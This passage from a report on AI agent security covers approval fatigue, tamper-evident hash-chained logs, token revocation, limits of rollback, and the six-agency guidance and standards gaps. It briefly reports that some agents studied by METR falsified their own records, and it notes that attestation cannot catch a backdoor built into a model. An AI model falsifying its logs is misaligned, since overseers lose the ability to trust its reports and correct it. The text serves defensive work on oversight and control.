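People stop reading approval requests that come too often. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and warn that attackers can exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum worries about an "illusion of oversight", in which users click through every request. Neither gives figures, but as an illustration, if an agent takes 300 actions a week and each approval takes ten seconds, the owner spends 50 minutes a week approving actions that are almost always fine. If the bank instead asks only about accounts it has never paid before, she might see two requests a week and have time to check each by phone.

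Approval also takes away some of the speed that makes agents useful. An agent that finds an urgent invoice at midnight must wait until the owner wakes up. The Forum doubts that people can review every output when many agents work in parallel.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This is sensible because an agent that misjudges a task may also misjudge whether to ask for approval. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. However, as with Bybit's signers, adding agents helps less if they all run on the same model or read the same forged email.

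### Finding and undoing a false change

Since some false changes will get through, a company also needs records that the agent can't alter. Some of the OpenAI agents that METR studied had falsified their own records. The six agencies recommend keeping agents in separate environments with no permission to write to logs. The bank or the broker can write the entries instead. The agencies also want the system to hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

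A log can also reveal tampering if each entry includes a hash of the one before. Deleting or changing an entry then breaks the chain from that point on. As with the hash of a ledger, the company should keep a copy of the log's latest hash where an intruder can't replace it.

Each log entry should name both the person and the agent. The agencies also recommend recording the agent's prompts, use of tools, memory and decisions, but they admit that such logs become very large and repetitive. Rerunning an agent may not reproduce its mistake, so the original record matters more.

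When someone notices a problem, they need to cut off the agent's access immediately, even in the middle of a task. Many servers check a token's signature and expiry date but not whether the issuer has revoked it, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker avoids this by checking for revocation before every action, and rejects tokens derived from a revoked one. However, the agents cannot act while the broker is down.

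Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself leave false records. Suppose it pays the flour supplier £800, but the owner revokes its access before it marks the invoice as paid. The books still show the debt, so the next agent may pay it again. The payment system can prevent the second payment by giving each invoice a unique number and accepting only one payment per number.

Repairing the records is harder than stopping the agent. The agencies advise developers to keep earlier versions of an agent so that they can return to one that behaved well. Returning to an earlier version replaces a faulty model or package but doesn't repair the data it has already changed. If the agent falsified an entry on Monday and the owner finds out on Thursday, restoring Sunday's backup would also erase three days of genuine sales. If the false change is months old, every recent backup will contain it.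 Correcting the false entry and anything calculated from it is usually better, but this requires a log detailed enough to identify them.

Some actions can't be undone. The bakery can't unsend an email, and a payment may become unrecoverable within hours. The agencies recommend sorting an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval where an error would be damaging. A bank can also hold the first payment to any new account for a day. The flour supplier would wait a day longer for its money after a genuine change of account, but the delay would give people time to catch a fraudulent one.

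### What the agencies and standards bodies ask for

CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced the six-agency guidance on 1 May. The other agencies are the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend most of the defences above and add several stricter ones:

- Each agent has its own cryptographic identity and appears on a trusted register, and systems refuse any agent or key that is missing from it.
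- An agent receives credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment it needs them.
- A central service checks the agent's identity and permission on every request, because a decision made when the agent started may be out of date.
- The agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code.

The last measure could catch an altered package, but not a backdoor that was in the approved model from the beginning. Signed records of a model's training have the same limit.

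The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would rule out resetting passwords and paying suppliers. They want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. The guidance is general advice with no test results behind it, and a company that followed all of it would give up many of the uses people buy agents for. But the Instagram takeovers and the attack on Hugging Face, which both became public after the guidance appeared, make it easier to defend.

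Formal standards are further behind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, whose priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security. According to Maiti, it had published no implementation guidance by March.

Older standards cover parts of the problem. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine of them, including OAuth, token exchange, mutual TLS and DPoP, with their eight requirements and found that none met all eight. By their reading, none fully provides prompt revocation or a complete log that reveals tampering, the two requirements that matter most after something has gone wrong. There is also no standard way to combine these standards so that a sub-agent automatically receives a token that is narrower, short-lived and bound to it.

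These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. One table lists the Model Context Protocol as partly supporting revocation and key changes, while another lists it as supporting neither. The overall finding holds either way, because no standard comes close to covering the whole list.

Many operators don't yet use the standards that exist. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which more than 40% of 7,973 working MCP servers on the internet offered their tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.
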